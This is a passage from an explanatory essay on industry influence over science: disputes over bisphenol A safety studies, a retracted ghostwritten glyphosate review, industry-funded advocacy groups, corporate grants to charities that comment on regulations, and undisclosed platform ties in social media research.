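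Vom Saal and Welshons think an unknown source of oestrogen contaminated the mice in Ashby's study. The untreated mice there had much larger prostates than untreated mice in vom Saal's laboratory, so DES may not have been able to enlarge them much further. But Ashby's mice were also heavier overall, and comparing organ weights between laboratories is a rough test.

Another possible explanation is less favourable to vom Saal. The evidence that DES affects the prostate at a dose as small as the one used, 0.2 micrograms per kilogram a day, came largely from his own laboratory. If that finding was wrong, DES would have had no effect even in a sound experiment. Another researcher, Gupta, independently reported the effect with both DES and BPA, which makes this explanation less likely. Adding a group on a larger dose of DES, with undisputed effects, would have helped to settle the matter. Without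 one, the two studies gave reason to doubt vom Saal's result but very little evidence that BPA was safe.

Incompetence does not convincingly explain every failure. A researcher quoted in *The Toxic Origins of Disease* says the industry hired people "who had no idea how to do the work", but one of vom Saal's students had trained the technician who removed the prostates in Ashby's study.

### The industry's reply and the CLARITY study

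In *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, Tyl (2009) defended the kind of study she had directed. These studies follow protocols that regulators have agreed in advance, usually with large groups of animals, established measures of harm and detailed records that inspectors can audit. University experiments are often smaller and use newer measures whose importance for health is unclear. In many of the studies on vom Saal and Welshons's list, the animals received BPA by injection or implant. People mostly swallow it, and the gut and liver inactivate most of a swallowed dose.

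These are good reasons to be cautious about the 109 positive studies, but they do not make the 11 null studies reliable, because careful records and large groups cannot compensate for using unresponsive rats. Regulators nevertheless gave standardised studies far more weight. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) based its 2007 and 2015 safe limits on two of Tyl's studies, as *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* recounts.

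The US government then tried to resolve the dispute by having both camps study the same animals. In *Consortium-Based Science*, Birnbaum, Bucher and colleagues (2012) described the collaborative approach of the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), the federal agency that paid for much of the university research. In the joint project, called CLARITY, an FDA laboratory bred and dosed thousands of rats under regulatory rules. Some rats received one of five doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram a day, and others received ethinylestradiol as a positive control. University teams received animals or tissue from the same experiment and measured the outcomes they thought mattered, without knowing which dose each rat had received.

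The FDA's part of the study, published in 2018, found few differences at low doses and no consistent pattern among them. Females in one part of the experiment had more mammary tumours at 2.5 micrograms, but not at higher doses, and the government scientists doubted that BPA was the cause. The FDA said the results supported its view that existing uses of BPA were safe. The positive control worked this time, at least at the higher of its two doses.

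The university teams reported changes in the brain, prostate, ovaries and other organs, many of them at the lowest dose. They thought a hormone might well have an effect that appeared at 2.5 micrograms and vanished at 250, but to the FDA's toxicologists this pattern looked like chance. A single experiment can hardly settle this, since either a hormonal effect or chance could produce the same scattered results. The obvious test would be to repeat the lowest dose in new animals and see whether the same organs changed. Vom Saal also objected that the FDA had again used a rat with a weak response to oestrogen, that feeding by tube stresses the animals, and that untreated rats in a preliminary study had BPA in their blood.

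Industry did not pay for CLARITY, yet the scientists still divided along much the same lines. This suggests that part of the gap in the 2005 table reflects a disagreement between regulatory toxicologists and hormone researchers about what counts as an effect. A company that wants a null result can still exploit this disagreement by hiring researchers from the tradition that tends to produce such results, which would be selective funding.

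### Europe's new limit and its critics

In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its daily limit for BPA from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, which is 20,000 times lower. Nearly everyone in Europe takes in more than the new limit. The decisive evidence was an effect on the immune system in mice, in which BPA had increased the number of a type of white blood cell.

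The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment formally disagreed. Both doubted that a rise in these cells in mice shows that people will become ill. The German institute proposed a limit of 0.2 micrograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's. That was still 20 times stricter than the limit EFSA had based on Tyl's work, so the dissent did little to vindicate the industry studies.

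From 2007 to 2023, EFSA's limit for bisphenol A fell from 50 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms, a factor of 250,000, with no comparable change in the chemical or how people use it. Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) responded in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* by calling for criteria for the studies on which agencies base such limits. Setting clear criteria before anyone knows which studies will meet them would also make it harder for sponsors to have their preferred type of study accepted by default.

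In December 2024, while scientists still disagreed about BPA, the European Commission banned it in materials that touch food, including can linings and plastic bottles. Most manufacturers were given 18 months to comply.

### The ghostwritten glyphosate review

Ghostwritten papers are written by company staff but published under the names of outside authors. In any count like vom Saal's, a researcher who sorts papers by declared funding may classify a ghostwritten one as independent, which would make the measured funding effect too small.

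In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a safety review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors were Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of Cantox, a Canadian firm. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an employee discussing plans for a new paper. To keep costs down, the company would write it and the outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the review by Williams, Kroes and Munro this way.

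The email is strong evidence that Monsanto staff helped to write the review, but it doesn't establish how much they wrote, and its author was describing events from some 15 years earlier. New York Medical College looked into this in 2017 and found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against ghostwriting. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, points out that the review thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to its exposure assessments. Lee's paper on Japanese wives has a similar acknowledgement. The review's acknowledgement may well have been true, but readers will not guess from it that the people thanked wrote part of the text.

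The revelation had little effect on how people used the paper. Alexander Kaurov, of Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, reported in a 2025 article that it was among the 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate, and that researchers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles kept citing it without criticism after 2017. Kaurov told the Science Media Centre, in *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, that people had long treated it as an independent and authoritative summary.

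Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, its co-editor-in-chief, said theirs was the first complaint he had received. He added that the journal could have acted in 2017, but the people who knew about the emails had not been in contact with the people who ran the journal. He investigated for about a month and published the retraction that November.

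Nestle (2026) lists the main reasons in the notice. Monsanto employees may have written parts of the article without credit, and the authors may have received undisclosed payments. Because nobody could tell which parts Monsanto had written, van den Berg could not determine how far the company had shaped the conclusions. He also objected that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies existed. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to him.

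### The case for reversing the retraction

In July 2026 a group of 66 scientists called on the journal to reinstate the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that van den Berg identified no scientific error or proven fraud. They say that the unpublished studies the review left out belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and that the review disclosed this. They add that later reviewers who saw all the studies reached the same conclusion.

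They also criticise the process, noting that van den Berg apparently did not contact the Monsanto scientists whom the review had thanked, that he did not mention the medical college's findings, and that the other editors did not sign the notice. The Rockefeller Family Fund had paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's work, and Borgert and colleagues link the fund to campaigns of litigation against industry. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision and says he made it independently.

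Fifty-six of the 66 declared no interests. The other ten, including Borgert, declared employment, consulting, or regulatory or legal work connected with glyphosate or with parties that might have an interest in it. These declarations covered only glyphosate and the previous five years. Several of the 56 work for Dow, a chemical company, or for Exponent, a consulting firm. The toxicologist Helmut Greim is also among the 56, although the letter relies on a 2015 review that listed him as lead author and a Monsanto employee as a co-author.

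Borgert and colleagues are right that van den Berg did not show the review to be wrong, and their explanation for the missing studies is reasonable. But readers of a review rely on its authors' judgement about which studies to trust, and they can't weigh that judgement without knowing who made it. Hidden authorship is therefore a more serious flaw in a review than in a table of measurements that others could check.

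The later work that Borgert and colleagues cite is also less independent than it sounds. Besides Greim's review, it includes a 2016 article by "four independent expert panels", with Williams as lead author. That article received an expression of concern and a lengthy correction in 2018 because its authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. Public agencies that examined the original studies provide better support. Borgert and colleagues note EFSA's 2017 statement that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its assessment. However, manufacturers pay for most of the studies that such agencies examine, so the agencies do not entirely escape the funding effect.

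Retraction Watch reports in *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) that Taylor & Francis is investigating whether Greim's 2015 review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland were ghostwritten. The same Monsanto email had suggested Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible signatories. Kirkland says the 2013 paper "was not ghostwritten", and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd" and notes that Greim's review named its Monsanto co-author. One of the people seeking the retractions, Jason MacLean, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

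A government memo makes Kirkland's denial harder to accept. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) summarises a *Mother Jones* investigation, which found that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper. The agency kept relying on the paper and did not tell the public.

### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The ghostwriting and the retraction don't settle whether glyphosate is dangerous. A ghostwritten paper can be correct, and retracting it removes an argument for safety without adding evidence of harm. In his retraction notice, Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

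In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The international agency asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while regulators also ask whether it does so at the doses people actually receive. The international agency relied on public research, while regulators also used manufacturers' unpublished studies. The two could therefore disagree even if neither had made a mistake, but the use of manufacturers' studies gives the funding effect a way to influence the regulators' conclusions.

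In November 2026 NIEHS released three reviews of the evidence on glyphosate and cancer, and readers drew opposite conclusions from them. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) says they contrast sharply with the EPA's position. Health Nerd, an epidemiology blogger, replies in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that the reviews contain no new data and that the two best human studies show no link between glyphosate use and non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. NIEHS's own summary concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study.

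In a large 2025 rodent study, cancers occurred mostly at a dose of 50 milligrams of glyphosate per kilogram of body weight a day. An adult weighing 75 kilograms would have to consume 3.75 grams a day to match that dose, far more than anyone would get from residues on food. This is reassuring for shoppers but less so for farm workers who spray the chemical.

Public funders can also have a stake in the results. NIEHS is part of the health department run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has campaigned against glyphosate for a decade and has directed large sums to research on it. Anyone who discounts Monsanto's papers because of who paid for them has the same reason to be wary of these reviews. Their cautious wording is some evidence that the scientists did not simply supply the answer Kennedy wanted.

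The EPA is reassessing glyphosate and told The New Lede that it would not rely on the retracted review (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). In September 2026 it joined the health department in a wider review (Gillam, *EPA and HHS Teaming Up on Expanded Review of Glyphosate Weedkiller Safety*, 2026). A great deal of money depends on the outcome. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of state lawsuits over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup, and the majority pointed to the EPA's approval of a label without one (Roll Call, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning*, 2026).

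## Science-advocacy groups funded by industry and presented as independent

A company that has paid for favourable research still has to persuade people to trust it, but regulators, judges and reporters discount what its own scientists say. The same argument is more convincing from a charity or a scientists' association that seems to have nothing to gain. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2010 email about outside support for Roundup, in which a Monsanto executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background". It also describes the lawsuit over New York City's ban on large sugary drinks. The judge who struck down the ban cited briefs from two groups representing ethnic minorities, and both had taken money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo.

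A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while an industry funds or directs it. People dispute the label because it implies both control and concealment. Accused groups usually reply that they sincerely hold their views and attract donors who share them. The accusers are often campaigners on the other side. The label also covers very different organisations. A tobacco company's public relations firm created one of the four groups below, while another has always been open about its industry funding.

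### The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition

In 1993 the EPA reported that second-hand smoke causes cancer. Philip Morris wanted to attack the agency's science but had little credibility on the subject. It hired APCO Associates, a public relations firm, for $37,500 a month plus expenses to build a coalition that would "link the tobacco issue with other more 'politically correct' products". Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"* quotes this phrase from an APCO memo. Makers of pesticides, food additives and cars also disliked regulation, so a group that criticised many rules at once could treat smoking as one example among several.

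One objective in APCO Associates' *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) was to make The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) "a credible source for reporters when questioning the validity of scientific studies". APCO advised starting outside Washington and New York, partly to avoid "cynical reporters from major media", and chose cities partly by where Philip Morris expected to be politically active in 1994. A version of the launch with a six-city media tour would cost $74,700.

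The spokesman for The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC) was Garrey Carruthers, a former governor of New Mexico, and the budget allowed $5,000 a month for him. Philip Morris budgeted $880,000 for the coalition in 1994. News releases called it a "grassroots-based, not-for-profit watchdog group". When someone in Denver asked who was paying for it, Carruthers replied that TASSC did not want to be "a crusader for a single industry".

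The coalition did have other supporters, including executives at Exxon, Dow and General Motors, and its news releases acknowledged that it had industry members. Philip Morris staff prepared answers for reporters that neither denied the company was a member or sponsor nor disclosed how much it gave. A careful reporter could therefore have learned that Philip Morris was one of many backers, but not that it had started the coalition and supplied most of the money.

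That became clear from the company's internal files. UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001) summarises an analysis of them by Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who found that Philip Morris had also promoted standards of proof so demanding that officials applying them would have disregarded the risk from passive smoking. Between 1994 and 2000, the company was connected to apparently independent seminars on "Good Epidemiology Practices" in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. Many scientists who attended may simply have wanted better epidemiology. Ong and Glantz agree that research should be rigorous, but they object to a company secretly helping to set a threshold that the evidence against its product could not meet.

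### The American Council on Science and Health

Elizabeth Whelan, a public health scientist trained at Harvard, founded the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH) in 1978 to oppose environmental and consumer groups that she thought exaggerated risks. The Sarah Scaife Foundation, which also funds conservative think tanks, gave $100,000 to start it. Whelan said at the time that the council would stay free of financial ties to companies with a stake in the topics it investigated.

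By the early 1980s, donors to the American Council on Science and Health included Dow, Monsanto and Chevron. In 1984 Georgia-Pacific, a leading maker of formaldehyde, paid for a brief that the council filed in a lawsuit over formaldehyde insulation, and the industry won. The council named its donors at first but reportedly stopped in the early 1990s.

In 2013 *Mother Jones* published the council's internal financial documents, which U.S. Right to Know's *American Council on Science and Health* says an employee had leaked. In the second half of 2012, 58% of donations came from corporations and large private foundations. Some of the 2012 gifts match positions that the council took in public:

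| Donor | Gift | Position of the council |
|---|---|---|
| Coca-Cola | $50,000 | Opposed New York City's ban on large sugary drinks |
| American Petroleum Institute | $37,500 | Defended fracking for natural gas |
| Altria (tobacco) | $25,000 | Promoted e-cigarettes as safer than smoking |
| Syngenta (pesticides) | $22,500 | Dismissed concerns about the weedkiller atrazine |

A table like this can't show whether the money or the opinion came first. The fundraising plans reveal more, because they were organised around current disputes. Staff apparently planned to bring up the Campaign for Safe Cosmetics, a consumer group, when they asked L'Oréal and Avon for money. In a 1992 memo, Whelan proposed asking a diet-food trade body and the company that marketed the sweetener Splenda to pay for publicising a paper in favour of artificial sweeteners, though the council may well have believed the paper.

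Gilbert Ross, the executive director, did not dispute that the documents were genuine. He told *Mother Jones* that the sources of support were "irrelevant to our scientific investigations" and that only facts counted, even when contributors disliked the outcome. The best evidence for his claim is that the council campaigned against cigarettes for decades, since a group that sold its opinions would probably have taken the tobacco industry's side much earlier.

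By 2012, though, the council and the tobacco companies agreed about e-cigarettes, and the council expected $338,200 from tobacco companies between July 2012 and June 2013. Many people without tobacco funding also think e-cigarettes are less dangerous than cigarettes. But when Ross argued for e-cigarettes in *Forbes*, he criticised opposing charities for not disclosing money from drug companies and did not mention his own group's tobacco money. The same reason for disclosure would seem to apply to the council.

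### The International Life Sciences Institute

Alex Malaspina, a senior vice-president at Coca-Cola, founded the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI) in 1978 and led it for many years. Food, drink and farm-chemical companies fund it, and it has 18 bodies around the world that organise research and conferences. ILSI does not hide its industry funding, but critics dispute its claim that none of these bodies "lobby, conduct lobbying activities, or make policy recommendations".

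*Are industry-funded charities promoting "advocacy-led studies" or "evidence-based science"?* (Steele, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) tested this claim with 17,163 pages of emails and attachments. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know had obtained them through five freedom of information requests to researchers at public institutions in the US. Two people read all the pages and compared notes. One of them, Gary Ruskin, belonged to the campaign group, but the team put the emails online so others could check its interpretation.

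In an email to Suzanne Harris, ILSI's executive director, and others, Malaspina called new US dietary guidelines "a real disaster" that could lead to taxes on soft drinks, and said the recipients must prepare a strong defence. In other emails, he looked for ways to win over the World Health Organization (WHO), whose director-general had supported policies against sugary drinks. Barbara Bowman, an official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, advised him on whom to approach, and resigned after the emails became public.

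These emails are strong evidence of what Malaspina thought ILSI was for, but weaker evidence of what it did. He no longer ran ILSI, and Harris received an email but may not have acted on it.

ILSI suspended its Mexican branch after the branch sponsored a conference that included discussion of taxes on soft drinks. In their study, Steele and colleagues first presented the suspension as punishment for failing to promote the industry's message. ILSI then sent them redacted minutes in which its leaders described the branch's conduct as lobbying or advocacy, in breach of ILSI's code. In a November 2019 correction, Steele and colleagues accepted that the emails needed reinterpreting. On ILSI's account, headquarters was enforcing its ban on lobbying. The minutes are not public, so outsiders can't judge how much the subject of the conference mattered.

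The WHO's executive board decided in January 2015 to end official relations with ILSI. Mars, the confectionery company, later said it would leave ILSI because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies". Its criticism is more persuasive than a campaigner's because Mars had been a member and sells sugary products. Harris had written in 2010 that ILSI had no hidden agenda and that its work served the public good, and ILSI maintained that position after Mars left.

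In China, the director and deputy director of ILSI's branch also worked for the country's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. Susan Greenhalgh, an anthropologist at Harvard, studied how the branch influenced Chinese obesity policy, which came to emphasise exercise over diet. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) summarises her work on ILSI. Some scientists worked with it because they already shared its views, while industry money influenced others, who did not always declare it. Others may not have realised how far the funders controlled the agenda. A single label like "front group" therefore poorly describes the range of people who can be involved in one organisation.

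ILSI has also worked on the rules for dealing with industry money. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* (2021) examines ILSI's principles on scientific integrity and conflicts of interest and argues that they weaken independent work on these topics. It compares ILSI's efforts with Philip Morris's campaign to change what counted as proof, which Ong and Glantz uncovered.

### The Global Energy Balance Network

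Coca-Cola had a much more direct role in the Global Energy Balance Network, which blamed obesity mainly on inactivity. The company stated in its proposal for the network that the purpose was to reduce obesity through the science of energy balance. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (2018) compares that aim with other language in the company's internal document and emails, according to which the network was to look like an "honest broker" while serving as a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity.

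James Hill, a professor at the University of Colorado, ran the Global Energy Balance Network, which received $1.5 million from Coca-Cola. According to Bertrand and colleagues, the company's chief health and science officer helped choose the network's leaders, edited its mission statement and suggested content for its website. Emails obtained by the Associated Press revealed the officer's involvement in 2015, and the network closed that year.

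*Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* (Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler, 2018) reports that one of the people central to creating the network, a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine, had received about $5.4 million from Coca-Cola for research on energy balance. The company may have chosen him because he already thought exercise was the neglected part of the problem. But a sincere belief in exercise does not explain why Coca-Cola edited the mission statement of an organisation that was supposed to be independent.

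Hill responded to criticism of such partnerships by asking for more industry money. He wrote in an email that companies tended to avoid attention, and that if they did, "our opponents will win and we will all lose". Coca-Cola publicly denied choosing the topics its sponsored researchers presented at a scientific congress, but *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* reports emails in which the same company officer took part in choosing them.

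### Corporate donations and comments to US regulators

These four groups are famous because journalists or researchers obtained their private papers, so they may not be typical. Bertrand and colleagues looked for a general pattern in the public comments that US federal agencies must invite and consider when they propose a rule. Companies and charities both comment, and some of the charities have recently received grants from those companies' foundations.

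The team started with 1,397 large US companies, of which 532 had charitable foundations. It took the foundations' grants from tax records and matched the recipients by name to organisations that submitted comments on rules between 2003 and 2016. About 11,000 of the charities that received grants commented on at least one rule. Most were ordinary charities, so the study covers corporate giving in general, and front groups are at most a small part of it.

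Bertrand and colleagues first tested whether a charity becomes more likely to comment on the same rules as its donor after a grant. Drug companies naturally give to health charities, and both comment on health rules, so the researchers compared each pair of company and charity with itself in other years rather than with other pairs. In an average year, the chance that a given pair commented on the same rule was 0.175%. A grant in that year or the one before raised it by 0.133 percentage points, a relative increase of 76%. Grants made after the comments were not associated with such an increase in the strictest version of the test.

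The 76% increase amounts to roughly 13 extra cases a year for every 10,000 pairs of companies and charities. Most grants do not lead to a comment. The pattern still matters to regulators because they see it often. For about 10% of the average company's comments, a charity it had recently supported also commented.

The team then measured how similar the comments were to each other. They converted each comment into a list of numbers based on its words, giving more weight to words that few documents contain. They used latent semantic analysis to group words that tend to occur together, so two comments could count as similar without using identical terms. The similarity score was the cosine of the angle between the two comments' lists, treated as directions in space. It is close to 1 for comments with the same mix of words and close to 0 for comments with nothing in common.

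After a recent grant, a charity's comments were more similar to its donor's by 6.1% of a standard deviation, compared with other comments by the same pair. This effect is small, and with a standard error of 3.5 points, the data are also compatible with no effect. Comparing charities more broadly gave a more precise estimate of 4.7%, but that estimate could also reflect companies giving to charities that already write as they do.

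Comments with similar wording could still express opposite opinions, so the researchers used a list of negative words to score how negative each comment was. Grantees' comments were no further in tone from their donors' comments than other charities' were, so the grants did not seem to be going to opponents. But they were no closer in tone either, which leaves some doubt about how far the extra similarity in wording reflects agreement.

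Finally, the team compared companies' comments with the discussion of comments that agencies publish with each final rule. When a recent grantee of the company had also commented, the discussion was more similar to the company's comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the company also received 33% more citations. Adjusting for how much the company spent lobbying the agency made no difference.

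This is evidence that regulators paid more attention to those companies, but it does not show that the rules changed. Companies might also enlist charities on the rules they care about most, and write better comments on those rules. Adjusting for lobbying only partly deals with this, because the lobbying records list the agency but not the rule.

Companies in the sample gave about $251 million a year to charities that commented on the same rules they did, nearly half of what the companies spent on lobbying the agencies in the study. Much of that giving was surely ordinary charity. In a separate study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

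### Patient organisations

Patient organisations have particular influence on health policy because officials see them as representing the people a decision will affect. Many take money from drug companies. *Financial relationships between patient and consumer representatives and the health industry* (2019) reviewed 23 studies, and the median share of organisations reporting industry money was 62% in questionnaires and 75% in surveys of their websites. How much organisations depend on this money varies widely. *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement* (2024) notes that industry supplied 98% of the funding of the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations in 2022, while *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare* (2026) finds that most groups do not depend on industry financially.

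Much less is known about whether the money affects what the groups say. A 2020 review in the *BMJ* by Alice Fabbri and colleagues covered 26 studies, only four of which compared organisations' funding with their positions. In those four, funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests. Each of the 26 studies covered a single period, so none could show whether a group had changed its position after receiving money.

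Later researchers have mostly studied the payments themselves. *Industry funding of patient organisations in the UK* (Gentilini and Parvanova, 2023) matched payments from 74 companies to 341 organisations with the diseases that the companies' drugs treat. *Five years of pharmaceutical industry funding of patient organisations in Sweden* (Mulinari, Vilhelmsson and colleagues, 2020) did a similar analysis of 1,337 payment reports. Such studies can show how companies choose whom to support. Learning whether the support changes what the groups say would require comparing their statements before and after a grant, as Bertrand and colleagues did with comments to regulators.

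### Groups that already agreed with their funders

Defenders of these arrangements usually say that companies look for groups that already agree with them. This is selective funding applied to advocacy, and it explains a good deal. Whelan distrusted environmentalists before Dow or Chevron gave her council money. In a 1993 budget document, the Mobil Foundation justified a $15,000 grant to the council by calling Whelan "an articulate spokes person" who often appeared as a counterpoint to public interest groups. Mobil evidently valued her existing opinions and wanted more people to hear them.

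The defence is less convincing in other cases. Bertrand and colleagues recount that the American Association of Pediatric Dentistry had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then described the evidence as "unclear" around the time of a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed comments against rooftop solar power that repeated a utility company's lobbying material word for word. The company was a donor, and the conference's director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities' position. These examples show that money can change a group's position, but critics picked them because they were striking, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

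The statistical evidence doesn't rule out either explanation. Bertrand and colleagues compared the same company and charity over time, so a general similarity in outlook can't account for the pattern. But a company could still donate just when a rule comes up on which it and the charity happen to agree. They consider such precise timing possible but think the explanation should be judged partly by how likely that timing is.

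A group that agreed with its sponsor before the first grant may still not be free to disagree later. The St Louis branch of the NAACP criticised coal in comments to the EPA and then lost its regular grant from Peabody, a coal company. When the branch president asked why, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends." Other grantees could learn from this that criticism might end their funding, even if nobody asked them to change what they wrote.

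Hidden funding could mislead the people it is meant to persuade even if it never changed any group's mind. Suppose ten charities have opinions about a proposed rule, five on a company's side and five against, but only two on each side can afford to comment. The company then funds its three silent allies so that they can comment too. The regulator receives five favourable comments and two unfavourable ones, although the charities are evenly split and every comment is sincere. A regulator who did not know about the grants, and so could not allow for the three extra comments, would probably take them as a sign that the company had unusually broad support.

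Corporate funding of these groups is difficult to trace. US corporate foundations list their grants in tax returns but omit the recipients' tax numbers, so Bertrand and colleagues had to match recipients by name and location. They could not trace gifts that companies made directly.

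## Social media research that depends on the platforms

Researchers who want to know how Facebook's feed affects people depend on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Only Meta has full records of what each user saw, and only Meta can change the feed to see what happens. By contrast, a scientist who distrusts the industry's studies of bisphenol A can buy the chemical and some rats and run another study. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, argue that researchers' dependence on platforms has no direct equivalent in the food or drug industries, where academics can often generate their own data.

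Access to data works as a second form of funding because it is valuable and the company decides who gets it. A researcher who takes no money may still need the company's goodwill for the next study. Access also helps careers. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that leading journals prefer studies with large datasets, which gives researchers with access an advantage.

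In the mid-2010s, most platforms let academics download data in bulk. They restricted this after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data without their consent. Meta has since closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and X (formerly Twitter) told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Even the earlier data mostly covered what people posted, with very little about what the feed showed them. Researchers also usually had to delete any post the platform had removed, so their samples understated the amount of harmful content.

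Outsiders also can't check the data they get. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. They had written several papers before learning that the dataset was missing a large share of users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

A company can also rule out a question by withholding the data needed to answer it. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, four laboratories will receive data on teenage users but may not ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Privacy may be a good reason for the restriction, but even careful work by the laboratories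 could not detect harm from such posts.

### Company ties in 295 articles

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how common ties to the platforms are. They collected 295 articles on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they looked for years in which Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded that person, or in which the person had collaborated with one of the companies' employees. (Google owns YouTube, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn.)

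The researchers identified ties using OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand. They counted an article as tied if at least one author had a tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

| Evidence of a company tie | Share of the 295 articles |
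|---|---|
| An author works for a company | 8% |
| A competing-interest statement declares one | 13% |
| Any sign in the published article | 20% |
| Any sign, including public records | 49% |

More than half of the articles with ties therefore did not disclose them. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

Some of this nondisclosure is probably careless. *Author Correction* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) amended an article on misinformation that had declared no competing interests, although its acknowledgements mentioned funding from Meta. Researchers may also disagree about whether an old collaboration counts as a competing interest. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of funding, collaboration and employment among the disclosed and undisclosed ties, which suggests that confusion about collaboration is not the main reason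 for nondisclosure.

Only 21% of the authors had a tie that they should have disclosed. To measure how concentrated company support was, the team counted the years in which each author had received funding from a company or collaborated with it, and added these up across companies. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the total. This is a share of years, not money, so a year with one joint paper counts as much as a year with a large grant. The 79% is also less extreme than it sounds, because if a fifth of authors shared all the support equally, the top tenth would still account for about half.

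Authors who wrote six or more of these articles almost always had industry ties. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company support may help people become prominent. Part of the pattern also arises because people who publish more have more co-authors, any of whom might work for Google.

Prominent researchers also judge other people's work as academic editors. Academic editors handled 167 of the articles, and 35% of those articles had an editor with a recent company tie, which none of the published articles disclosed. Editors were more likely than authors to have ties (34% compared with 21%), but the comparison is not quite fair because the team searched only the editors' CVs. Public records showed only 14% of the years of company funding found for editors, so the 49% for articles may well be too low.

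### How the 80% estimate is built

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about 80% of the articles had a tie to industry through an author, an editor or a reviewer. They start from 194 articles with known ties through authors or editors, which is 66% of the total. The other 101 could still have had a reviewer with ties, but journals rarely name reviewers. The team found 82 named reviewers, on 49 articles, and 29.9% of them had recent ties. If each of the 101 articles had two reviewers, and each reviewer had the same chance of a tie, the chance of at least one tie is:

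1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 0.51

This adds about 51 articles:

(194 + 51) ÷ 295 ≈ 0.83

The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with a 95% range from 74% to 85%.

The last 14 percentage points depend on unidentified reviewers. Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't, and articles whose authors and editors have no company ties may also tend to get reviewers without ties.

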